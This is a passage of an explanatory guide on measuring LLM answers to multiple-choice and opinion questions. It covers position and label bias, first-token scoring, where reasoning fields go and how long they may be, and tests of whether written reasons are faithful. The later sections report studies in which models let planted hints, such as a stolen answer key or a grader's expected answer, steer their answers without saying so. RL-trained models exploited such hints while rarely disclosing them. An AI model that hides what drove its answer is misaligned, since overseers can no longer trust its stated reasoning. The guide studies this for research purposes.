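| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Reasoning before the answer usually narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues go further and call models with hidden reasoning nearly immune, but the only such models they tested on multiple-choice questions were two from DeepSeek. Their test also changes label and position together, so it can't show which of the two causes a gap.

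A model can change many of its answers while its accuracy stays nearly the same. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of the options in 1,700 questions, keeping each label with its text. GPT-6.1-sol, at low reasoning effort, chose a different option on 170 of them. It lost 56 correct answers, gained 62 and swapped one wrong answer for another 52 times, so its score rose by only six questions. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the general-purpose models also changed some answers when Song and colleagues repeated the original order.

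On law-school admission questions, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that shuffling the answer choices changed whether frontier models answered correctly on 0.5% to 6.2% of items, and small models on 25% to 30%. Gains and losses were about equal, and there was no systematic position bias.

Exams probably understate position bias on opinion questions, because an option's position has little effect when a model can identify the correct answer. In an extreme case from *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the options of legal exam questions without the questions. It picked the last option 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests judgements about international crises, is closer to a survey. With five options in random order, a Claude model chose the first 22.1% of the time in escalation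 scenarios, compared with an expected 20%.

The riverside options may be more sensitive to order than most because they form a rough scale from full closure to no change. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) tested models that assign probabilities directly to the listed options instead of writing an answer. When the options were shown in two random orders, the models made the same choice on 58.1% to 78.0% of items if the options formed a scale, and on at least 95.6% if they were unordered categories. Chat models may behave differently.

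### Reading the first token

When the options are labelled, a researcher can get the model's answer without generating any text. In first-token scoring, the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of its reply and takes the most probable letter as the answer. This takes little compute, always gives a valid answer and shows how close the second most probable letter was.

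A model might not start its answer with a letter. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.90 and "C" has 0.04, first-token scoring may return "C" even though the model would have written "Sure, I'd choose A." *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) found that the probabilities of the four letters added up to zero for 17 of 26 small models, but the method still returned a letter each time, mostly "A".

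Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the first token with the written answer for six models. On 414 opinion questions, the two disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, disagreement ranged from 9.0% to 51.4% across the six models. Refusals caused much, but far from all, of the mismatch on the opinion questions.

Stricter instructions usually helped, but an example of the format could make results worse. After an example ending in "Answer: C", first-token scoring gave "C" about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

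The written answers were also more consistent across ten option orders for five of the six models. Refusals may explain part of this, since a model that refuses in every order counts as perfectly consistent. But a follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (2024), found similar results for accuracy and label bias, except with Mistral-7B. For Gemma-7B, the first token and the written answer did not match 56.8% of the time, and the written answers were more accurate even after PriDe corrected the first-token scores.

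Both studies used old models, and there doesn't seem to be a direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026. The mismatch may well be smaller now, since it was already smaller in the larger models. Putting the reasoning field first creates a different problem. The software has to read the probabilities where the letter appears, and by then the reason may have changed them.

### Checking the letter against the text

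Suppose the model returns this reply to the labelled riverside question:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "Drivers need the road all year, and the present speed limit already keeps walkers safe.",
  "letter": "C"
}
```

The reason supports D, "Keep it open", but the software sees a valid letter and records a vote for a lower speed limit. Now suppose the prompt had also asked for the exact text:

```json
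{
  "reasoning": "Drivers need the road all year, and the present speed limit already keeps walkers safe.",
  "answer": "Keep it open",
  "letter": "C"
}
```

The text belongs to D, so a program can flag the reply without understanding the reason.

The text should probably come before the letter. Once the model has written "C", it may copy the text next to "C" in the list. If the letter is wrong, the two fields would then agree on the wrong option. This follows from how models copy but isn't a measured result.

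Constrained decoding can also make the check useless. If the schema has a single enum with entries such as "C. Keep it open, but lower the speed limit", then once the model writes "C", the software blocks any text except the one listed with C, so the letter and text always match. If the letter and text are separate fields, each with its own enum, they can still differ.

A mismatch shows that something went wrong, but not what. "Keep it open" is also what remains when the model stops too early while copying option C, and the reason helps to tell the two faults apart:

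| Letter | Text | Reason supports | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Keep it open | D | Wrong letter |
| C | Keep it open | C | Copy stopped early |
| C | Keep it open, but lower the speed limit | D | Unclear; the check finds nothing |

The extra field adds a few tokens to each reply and brings back the copying errors that labels were meant to avoid. When the fields don't match, it is safest to report the reply separately, like other invalid replies. If mismatches are common, the researcher can read a sample and decide which field to trust. Using the reason to choose between the fields in each reply may be acceptable in a poll, but not in a study of faithfulness, where it would make reasons look more faithful than they are.

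### When to use each

It is better to ask for a label when the options are long or nearly identical, because copying errors are then most likely or most harmful. For example, if two versions of a contract clause differ by a single "not", the model should return a letter.

Numbers don't reliably fix label bias, and they can add meaning of their own when the options form a scale. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes a test for this that runs the question once with 1 as "very negative" and 5 as "very positive", runs it again with the numbers reversed, and compares the classes chosen.

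When the options are few and short, asking for the text is usually better, especially if the researcher is worried about order effects. Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with dashes and asked 13 open models for the full text. The variance in accuracy across positions of the correct answer was about a third of what it was with letters, and average accuracy fell only slightly. On average, there was no benefit for questions with ten options or for two of the models. In most of the tests, they also moved the correct answers in the worked examples, which the models could exploit. They left the examples alone on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the variance still fell by about half. They accepted paraphrases, so strict matching would have rejected some answers they counted as correct.

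Asking for text removes the letters, but the options still appear in some order. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that read images and text remained sensitive to that order without labels. Ahnert and colleagues found that small models often changed their choices between lettered and full-text lists, so a survey should keep one format throughout.

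Rotating the options spreads a position bias evenly but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model's answers to the riverside question would split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% without the bias, but in a fifth of its replies it picks whichever option comes first. With full rotation, the measured split would be 53%, 21%, 13% and 13%. The ranking stays the same, but the majority looks smaller than it is.

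## How the reasoning field is placed and limited

The riverside reply puts a reasoning field of up to 200 characters before the answer. The order determines whether the written reason can change the answer. The limit can leave the reason unfinished, and one kind of limit can also cause the answer to be lost.

### Before or after the answer

A reason written after the answer can only explain or defend it, and answering first can greatly reduce accuracy when the answer takes several steps to work out. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave maths problems to Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, and asked for either the reasoning or the answer first. Across three sets of problems, the model lost up to 67% of its accuracy when it answered first. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it got only about 23% right when answering first.

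Yu, Fu and colleagues also tested LLaDA, a diffusion model, which drafts all the tokens of a reply together and revises them over many steps, keeping the ones it is most confident about. LLaDA lost at most 14% of its accuracy when the answer came before the reasoning in the text, apparently because it could still settle the reasoning first. With 256 steps available, it settled on the answer to a simple sum after about 10 steps and the answer to a nested formula after about 203. When it was made to fill in the tokens from left to right, it settled on both answers within 14 steps. The rest of this section is about left-to-right models, which write fields in the order they appear in the text.

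A model with hidden reasoning may settle on an option before it writes either field. But hidden reasoning also lets it reason before choosing, even if the answer comes first.

| Hidden reasoning | Order of fields | Can the written reason change the answer? | What the answer can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Reason, answer | Yes | The prompt and the written reason |
| No | Answer, reason | No | The prompt only |
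| Yes | Reason, answer | Yes, but the choice may already be settled | The prompt, the hidden reasoning and the written reason |
| Yes | Answer, reason | No | The prompt and the hidden reasoning |

A researcher may not know in advance whether a given reply will involve hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, hidden reasoning is on by default in the newest Claude models, and some, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reject any request to turn it off. But the model determines how much to think and may skip hidden reasoning for a simple question. In a batch of 1,000 riverside replies, only some could therefore follow hidden reasoning.

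A program can tell which responses used hidden reasoning, because those responses contain a "thinking" block. On the newest models this block is empty by default. Researchers can request its text, but they get only a summary written by a different model, so they can't read the original reasoning to see where the model made its choice. If the written reason must be the only reasoning, the study should use a model whose hidden reasoning can be turned off, such as Claude Sonnet 5.

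### How providers fix the order of fields

With OpenAI's structured outputs, the model writes fields in the order the schema lists them, and the schema must mark every field as required. The riverside schema lists "reasoning" before "answer", so nothing more is needed to make the model write its reasoning first.

Anthropic also follows the order of the schema, but puts all required fields before all optional ones. If the schema lists the reason before the answer but marks only "answer" as required, Claude will write the answer first and then the reason, if it gives one. This mistake is easy to miss because the reply is still valid and the reason reads just as well. Marking both fields as required prevents it.

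Google's rules for field order have changed. An example in *structured output*, an older version of Google's Gemini documentation, sets the order with a separate list called "propertyOrdering". In a later announcement, *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, Google promises "better adherence" to the order of the fields, which is weaker than a guarantee. Checking the raw text of some replies from any provider is worthwhile, because some programs rearrange the fields when they save an object, so the stored copy may not show the order in which the model wrote them.

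If the prompt describes the format but no schema enforces it, the model can swap the order of the fields.

### Three kinds of limit

A researcher can limit the reason with an instruction in the prompt, a maximum length in the schema or a cap on output tokens. The schema's maximum can work in two ways, so the table has four rows.

| Limit | What enforces it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
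| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing except the model's compliance | The reason may run over, but the JSON and the answer are intact |
| Maximum length in the schema, applied during writing | The decoder | The field closes, perhaps in mid-word, and the answer follows |
| Maximum length in the schema, checked afterwards | The researcher's software | The whole reply arrives, then fails the check |
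| Cap on output tokens | The provider | The text stops, the JSON is broken and the answer may be missing |

An overrun of the prompt's limit is usually harmless, since the answer is still there. The researcher can keep the long reason, trim it or discard the reply. Trimming sounds like the tidy solution, but it can change what a reason appears to support. Suppose the model writes this reason, which has 251 characters:

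```text
Closing the road every weekend would give walkers more space, cut noise and help the cafés. It would also make the riverside safer for children and draw visitors from the rest of the region. But the detour is long, and the shops need drivers all year.
```

The first 200 characters end at "But the d". If the software trims the reason after the reply is complete, the model has already taken the last sentence into account and may well have answered "Keep it open". The stored reason then supports closing the road, and anyone who compares it with the answer will see a contradiction that the software created.

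If the decoder enforces the limit while the model is writing, the reason ends at the same point, but the model then chooses an answer without having written the case against closure. It may well choose "Close it every weekend", which matches the reason, but then the limit has changed the vote.

### Which providers enforce a maximum length

JSON Schema, the standard language for such schemas, has a keyword for this purpose, "maxLength". A researcher could add it to the riverside schema:

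```json
"reasoning": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200}
```

Anthropic's API doesn't support the keyword and returns an error if a request contains it. Most of the company's software kits remove the keyword before sending the schema and add the limit to the field's description instead. The limit then reaches Claude only as an instruction, so it can still write 230 characters. Some kits check the reply against the original schema afterwards. A reason one character too long can fail that check, and a program that discards failed replies would lose a good answer with it.

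OpenAI's support for "maxLength" is less clear. Its guide lists two constraints on strings, "pattern" and "format", and mentions "maxLength" only among the features that fine-tuned models don't support. This could mean that other models do support it. An unsupported schema produces an error, so one request should show whether the API accepts "maxLength". The researcher can then test whether the decoder enforces the limit by setting it to 20 characters and asking for a long reason.

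"Pattern" might be used to limit the string's length instead. It makes a string match a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, and `^.{0,200}$` matches any single line of up to 200 characters. Anthropic accepts only simple regular expressions and warns that large ranges may cause an error, so 200 might be too many.

Google's *Structured outputs*, the current Gemini guide, lists only "enum" and "format" as constraints for strings and advises developers to validate the values in their own code. For all three companies, then, it is safest to assume that the model will try to follow only the limit stated in the prompt, and to measure the length of every reason after it arrives.

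### When the token cap cuts off the reply

A cap on output tokens is the only limit here that every provider enforces strictly, but it applies to the whole reply and not to one field. At the cap, the text simply stops:

```text
{
  "reasoning": "Walkers crowd the riverside in summer and few come in winter, so a seas
```

The string has no closing quotation mark, the object has no closing bracket, and there is no answer. If the answer came first, the program could probably still recover it from the broken reply, but the written reason couldn't have influenced it. Raising the cap is a better solution.

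A reason of 200 characters takes roughly 50 tokens in English, and the whole riverside reply might take 80. A cap of 100 tokens would fit that reply but may leave no room for hidden reasoning. Anthropic counts hidden reasoning towards the cap even when it doesn't return the text, so the model could use all 100 tokens before it writes the first bracket. A low cap also doesn't make the written reason concise, because the model usually isn't given the number and can't adjust the length to fit.

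A program can detect these replies without inspecting the JSON. Anthropic gives "max_tokens" as the reason for stopping, and OpenAI gives "length" or marks the response as incomplete, depending on the interface.

An experiment in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows how much a cap can distort a result. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 100 competition maths problems, either freely or by filling in a long JSON form with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and a check of the steps.

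| Format and cap | Replies that hit the cap | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning, 2,048 tokens | 0% | 88.7% |
| JSON form, 2,048 tokens | 49% | 52.5% |
| JSON form, 4,096 tokens | 9% | 81.7% |
| JSON form, 8,192 tokens | 2% | 84.0% |

Most of Haiku's loss in maths accuracy with JSON disappeared when the model had room to finish, which the first two rows alone don't show. Fan's software took the last number in a broken reply as its answer, so it marked most of the unfinished replies wrong. In exact-text selection, those replies would be invalid, which is easier to notice than a wrong answer.

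### How closely models keep to a length

A character limit is hard for a model to follow because models write in tokens, which vary in length. For example, "weekends" may be one token and "cafés" two. The model has to estimate the length of its reason before it finishes the sentence. A limit of one sentence or 30 words is probably easier to follow, but a one-sentence limit gives the researcher less control because a sentence can be very long.

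*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Models were told to stay under 50 words on maths problems and under 10 on reading comprehension. The median reply from the larger models fell from 197 tokens to 78. By the common rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token, 78 tokens is about 58 words, so many replies may still have gone over the limit. This estimate is rough, since formulas use more tokens per word than prose does.

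Han, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *From Long to Short*, limited the number of reasoning steps instead of words. They told Llama-3.1-8B to solve maths problems in at most a given number of steps and sampled 16 solutions to each problem. Tighter limits led to shorter solutions, but a few were very long even under the tightest limit. Researchers would miss these if they looked only at the average length.

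Both results suggest that a model treats a limit as something to aim for. It helps to ask for less than the real maximum. Suppose a model's reasons average 180 characters when the prompt allows 200, with a standard deviation of 20. If the lengths follow a bell curve, about 16% of the reasons will be too long. If a request for 170 characters brings the average down to 150 and the spread stays the same, fewer than 1% will exceed 200. (These figures are invented, but a pilot run of 50 replies would give real ones.)

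Discarding replies whose reasons still exceed the length limit can bias the result, because some options take more words to defend and replies choosing them may be lost more often. Keeping the answer and flagging the reason avoids this.

### What the format costs in accuracy

Fan also asked GPT-4o-mini to solve the 100 maths problems under increasingly restrictive formats. JSON mode is an OpenAI setting that guarantees valid JSON but not that it will contain particular fields. In a forced function call, the model must return values for a program to use, and in practice it writes no free text before them.

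| How GPT-4o-mini had to reply | Correct | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| Long JSON form, described in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

The nine-point drop in JSON mode could be due to chance. The other two drops are far too large to be chance, and they seem to have different causes. The function call left the model without a place to reason freely. When Fan made the call optional, GPT-4o-mini nearly always wrote ordinary text instead and scored 57%.

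The token cap can't explain the result for the long form, because those replies were longer than the free-reasoning ones and none of them reached the cap. Raising the cap to 8,192 tokens increased the score only from 34% to 36%. Longer instructions don't fully explain the result either. Fan wrote a prose version of the prompt that asked for the same content without JSON. Averaged over three runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with free reasoning, 53.7% with the prose version and 34.3% with the JSON form.

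Fan attributes the loss to the model having to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and the order of fields while it solves the problem. A model near the limit of its ability can't do both well. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-4o-mini recovered most of its loss when it reasoned freely first and then converted the solution to JSON. But the long form differs from simpler ones in several ways, including the number of fields and how deeply they are nested, so it isn't clear which difference causes the loss.

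A separate set of runs varied the form while keeping the problems the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Free reasoning | Answer only | One reasoning field | Structured steps | Long form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
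| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

The form with one reasoning field is the closest to the riverside format, and none of the four models lost more than a point with it. The JSON in a riverside reply is therefore unlikely to do much harm by itself. But Fan put no limit on the length of the reasoning field, and a maths solution rarely fits into the riverside limit of 200 characters, or about 50 tokens. On the problems that both Claude models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

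GPT-4o fell to 17%, which shows how badly a model can do when it has no room to reason. Oddly, the other three models did almost as well with only an answer field. They may have written out their working before the JSON, which was possible because the prompt described the format but no schema enforced it.

Sonnet's result for the long form is also less reliable than it looks. When Fan repeated that condition later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its results for the other formats stayed about the same. Fan attributes the difference to a change by the provider. That may be right, but the difference appeared in only one format, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim that strong models handle any form without loss.

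On 133 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the even stronger Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% with free reasoning and 91.0% with JSON. Turning on hidden reasoning raised the JSON score to 94.7%. The gap between free reasoning and JSON could be due to chance with or without hidden reasoning.

### The dispute since 2024

Most of this work responds to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam and colleagues tested several models with JSON and two other formats. According to Fan's summary, format instructions made reasoning considerably worse, and stricter formats did more harm.

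Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. By Fan's account, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found no causal effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found losses mainly in open models and little or none in most commercial ones. They recovered most of the loss by separating the reasoning from the formatting. Ray (2026) found that strictly enforcing a schema made every reply valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points.

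These results are easier to reconcile if the loss in accuracy depends on how hard the task is for the model. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four of Fan's main models, JSON changed their scores by four points or less. But Fan didn't test constrained decoding, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of blocking tokens. Li's restaurant orders are better evidence on that point, because enforcement was tested there, and it barely changed the share of correct orders for most models.

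### When a shorter reason helps

A word limit can make answers more accurate. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks and picked out the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Seven models then answered those problems again with and without a word limit. The limit raised the accuracy of the larger models from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered that of the smaller ones from 84.4% to 81.3%. Both groups did worse when asked for an answer with no reasoning than when asked for a brief reason.

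Hakim concludes that writing at length causes large models to make errors. That may happen, but the study exaggerates the benefit of brevity because it selected problems that the large models had got wrong with the original prompt. The models always picked the most probable token, so the same prompt would mostly produce the same errors again, while almost any change to the prompt would correct a few of them. Any different instruction would probably have produced some of the 26-point gain. Running the short prompt on all 1,485 problems would show whether brevity helps overall.

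On two of the benchmarks, the larger models overtook the smaller ones under the word limit. Hakim treats this as proof that the larger models were more capable all along, but the two benchmarks contain only 13 and 11 of the selected problems.

Han and colleagues offer better evidence that a model can often reach the same answer in fewer words. Their method tries different length limits on each problem and tightens them as long as the model's most common answer stays the same. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 94.4% with solutions averaging 83 tokens. Another method, which sampled solutions without a limit and kept the shortest one with the most common answer, scored 94.2% with 181 tokens.

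The right limit differs from problem to problem, and finding it took up to 64 attempts per problem. When the limit was too tight, the models tended to stay within it and get the answer wrong. A fixed limit of 200 characters allows the same length of reasoning for every question, however hard it is.

### From mathematics to opinions

Nearly all of these measurements come from mathematics, where a missing step usually means a wrong answer. A model can choose between the riverside options after weighing one consideration or none. Answering before reasoning, or writing only 200 characters, may therefore do less harm to an opinion than to a calculation.

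The few results from other subjects are mixed. On exam questions in law, physics and philosophy, Fan's long form lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 19 points and GPT-4o's by 11, so it can reduce weaker models' scores outside mathematics too. It raised Haiku's law score by 15 points but lowered its physics score by 13. Fan suggests that law questions benefit from going through the options one by one, while physics needs an unbroken chain of steps. The explanation is plausible, but each figure comes from a single run on 100 questions.

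The riverside question is probably more like a law question than a physics question, since the model has to compare four options. If so, the limit matters because it leaves only 50 characters for each. A model that can't discuss all four will tend to write about the one it was already most likely to pick.

Hakim's word limit didn't help the larger models catch up on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a short passage. With a 10-word limit, their deficit rose from 23.5 points to 24.3. Hakim thinks this is because the questions require the model to combine several sentences of the passage, which takes more words. In the survey simulations by Ahnert and colleagues, a reasoning field with no length limit slightly hurt predictions of votes but helped with questions on social change.

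The riverside question is a matter of opinion and has no correct answer, so a researcher would have to measure whether the limit changes how replies split between the options. One way is to collect 1,000 replies at each of three limits (100, 200 and 1,000 characters), using the same model and otherwise the same prompt. If half of the replies favour keeping the road open, a difference of less than about 4.4 percentage points between two of these runs could easily be chance. A larger difference would mean that the limit on the reason had affected the answer.

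## Testing whether a written reason reflects the choice

A model can give its reason before its answer and stay within the length limit, and the reason can still have little to do with why it chose that option. This matters to a researcher who reads the reasons to learn which considerations influenced the model, but not to one who only counts votes.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and agreement

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the choice. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but doesn't describe how the model reached the prediction. They think this may be the worst case, since the judge believes the explanation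 shows the model's reasoning.

A third property is agreement, which means that the reason supports the option the model returned. Researchers sometimes measure agreement and call it faithfulness. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) does this. In that study, models reasoned about survey questions from the point of view of a particular group, such as liberals, and then chose a listed answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the reasoning, without being told the group, and tried to infer the answer. The reasoning counted as faithful if Claude's inferred answer matched the model's.

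GPT-4.1 passed this test 95.7% of the time and Llama 3 8B 79.1%. Llama's rate rose to 94.6% after training on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 Mini. But some of that reasoning was written to fit an answer already supplied, because whenever GPT-4.1 Mini picked a wrong answer, the researchers gave it the right one and asked for a rationale to match.

The test can also fail an accurate reason. On a set of moral dilemmas, the researchers read 20 pieces of reasoning that had failed, and in all 20 the model weighed more than one side. Such reasoning might accurately describe a close decision. An accurate reason would also fail if the model then copied only part of its option.

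### Why the tests use behaviour

A model makes its choice through billions of arithmetic operations, which don't give researchers a list of considerations to compare with the written reason. Human raters can't tell whether the reason reflects the choice either. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already understood the model wouldn't need an explanation, so raters' scores measure how plausible the reason sounds. Some methods examine a model's internal states, but they require access that companies rarely give to their commercial models.

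A researcher can instead treat the reason as a claim about how the model behaves. For example, the reason "Walkers crowd the riverside in summer and few come in winter" implies that the answer should change if winter turns out to be just as busy. The three tests below check different implications, and their results don't always agree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions.

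Jacovi and Goldberg also suggest asking how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, and whether that is good enough for the purpose, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. They argue that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a case where it departs from the model's reasoning.

### Adding a cue

The first test plants an influence that the researcher knows about:

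1. Ask the question without the cue and record the answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a different option and ask again.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the option the cue points to.
4. Count how many of the reasons in those cases mention the cue.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) popularised this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues to the prompt, such as a telling pattern in the positions of the answers or an answer attributed to an authority. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, the cues shifted answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

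The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the question led to the reasoning and the reasoning alone led to the answer, two prompts that produce much the same reasoning should produce the same answer. In these experiments the answers differed, so the cue must have influenced the answer other than through the reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) then tested models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, they inserted six kinds of hint into exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In a related experiment, models trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) learned to exploit hints more often, but mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

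### How often newer models mention the cue

*Lie to Me*, from March 2026, extends the test to 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Young took 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA and picked a wrong answer to each at random. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to that wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five text hints changed the model's answer to the wrong one they pointed to in 10,276 cases. The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to position A, influenced too few answers to be useful.

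Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. By this standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Parameter count explained little of the variation.

A second method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three other models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The table shows both rates for each text hint.

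| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in a metadata tag | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

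The first column paraphrases the hints. The gap between mentioning a hint and presenting it as a ground for the answer is widest for the professor hint. Models nearly always named the professor, but in many cases Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning didn't use the professor's view to support the answer. For example, a model might write that a professor favours B, work through the physics, and conclude that the physics also favours B. Whether this counts as an acknowledgment depends on the definition.

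The ranking of the models is only roughly stable across the two methods, although Young calls it stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by the first method and first by the second.

The results also aren't good evidence of progress since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the provider may have updated the model.

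These rates come from the models' long chains of thought, whereas the riverside reason is part of the reply itself. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases from the same experiment where a model had followed the hint:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and reply | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
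| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reply contained a keyword in only about a third of the cases. GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme example, with keywords in 93.0% of its chains of thought but none of its 819 replies.

The comparison probably overstates how much the models leave out of a reply. Keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can turn up by accident in thousands of tokens of reasoning. The prompt also included an instruction to select exactly one answer, and Young doesn't describe any request for a reason, so some replies may have contained little more than a letter. Models might mention more when a reasoning field explicitly prompts them for a reason. Still, a researcher who sees only the field shouldn't assume that it includes everything in the hidden reasoning.

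### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

The second test changes the reasoning but not the question. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, the answer probably didn't depend on it.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model with 175 billion parameters questions from eight multiple-choice benchmarks and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. The reasoning averaged four sentences. They ran two main versions of the test:

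- Cutting: keep none of the reasoning, then the first sentence, then the first two and so on, and ask for the answer each time.
- Corrupting: put a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there and ask for the answer.

In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the answer choices, and chose 4.67% instead. The written steps influenced that answer.

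In the table, the scores for cutting and corrupting are roughly the share of altered versions that led to a different answer. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Cutting | Corrupting | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
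| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the last three benchmarks, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA. The model could answer most of the science questions without the reasoning, so what it wrote about them largely justified answers it had already reached.

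The LogiQA row is more interesting for a survey. Reasoning changed many answers, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, but raised the score by only one point. Poll questions have no correct answers to score, so a researcher has to count changed answers directly, as this test does.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, which did not improve accuracy. This suggests that the benefit of reasoning came from what the model wrote and not just from the extra computation. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the exact phrasing doesn't seem to have carried hidden information that helped the model answer.

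Larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, but the trend didn't hold across all sizes. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which tests whether the finding holds for other models, reports that the most faithful model in the original family had 13 billion parameters, in a range from 810 million to 175 billion. Larger models probably relied less on their reasoning because a more capable model can answer more questions without working them out in writing. If so, the test gives different results for the same model on easy and hard questions.

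A researcher could corrupt the riverside reason by changing "few come in winter" to "just as many come in winter" and letting the model continue from the reason to the answer. The reason then supports closing the road every weekend, not just in summer. If the model still returns "Close it on summer weekends only", the sentence about winter probably didn't produce the choice. The result is harder to interpret when the model has hidden reasoning, because it may still be following that reasoning, which the researcher hasn't changed.

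Corrupting a written reason to see whether the answer changes can't detect what the reason omits. A cue may lead the model to write a one-sided reason, which may then lead to the answer. Corrupting that reason would change the answer, so the reason would pass the test even though it doesn't mention the cue.

### Predicting answers to related questions

The third test asks whether the reason tells an observer something useful about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, first released in February 2026, turn this into a number:

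1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer, which is another model, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts how the first model will answer a related question.
3. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the related question, and the researchers check both predictions.

They call the measure normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

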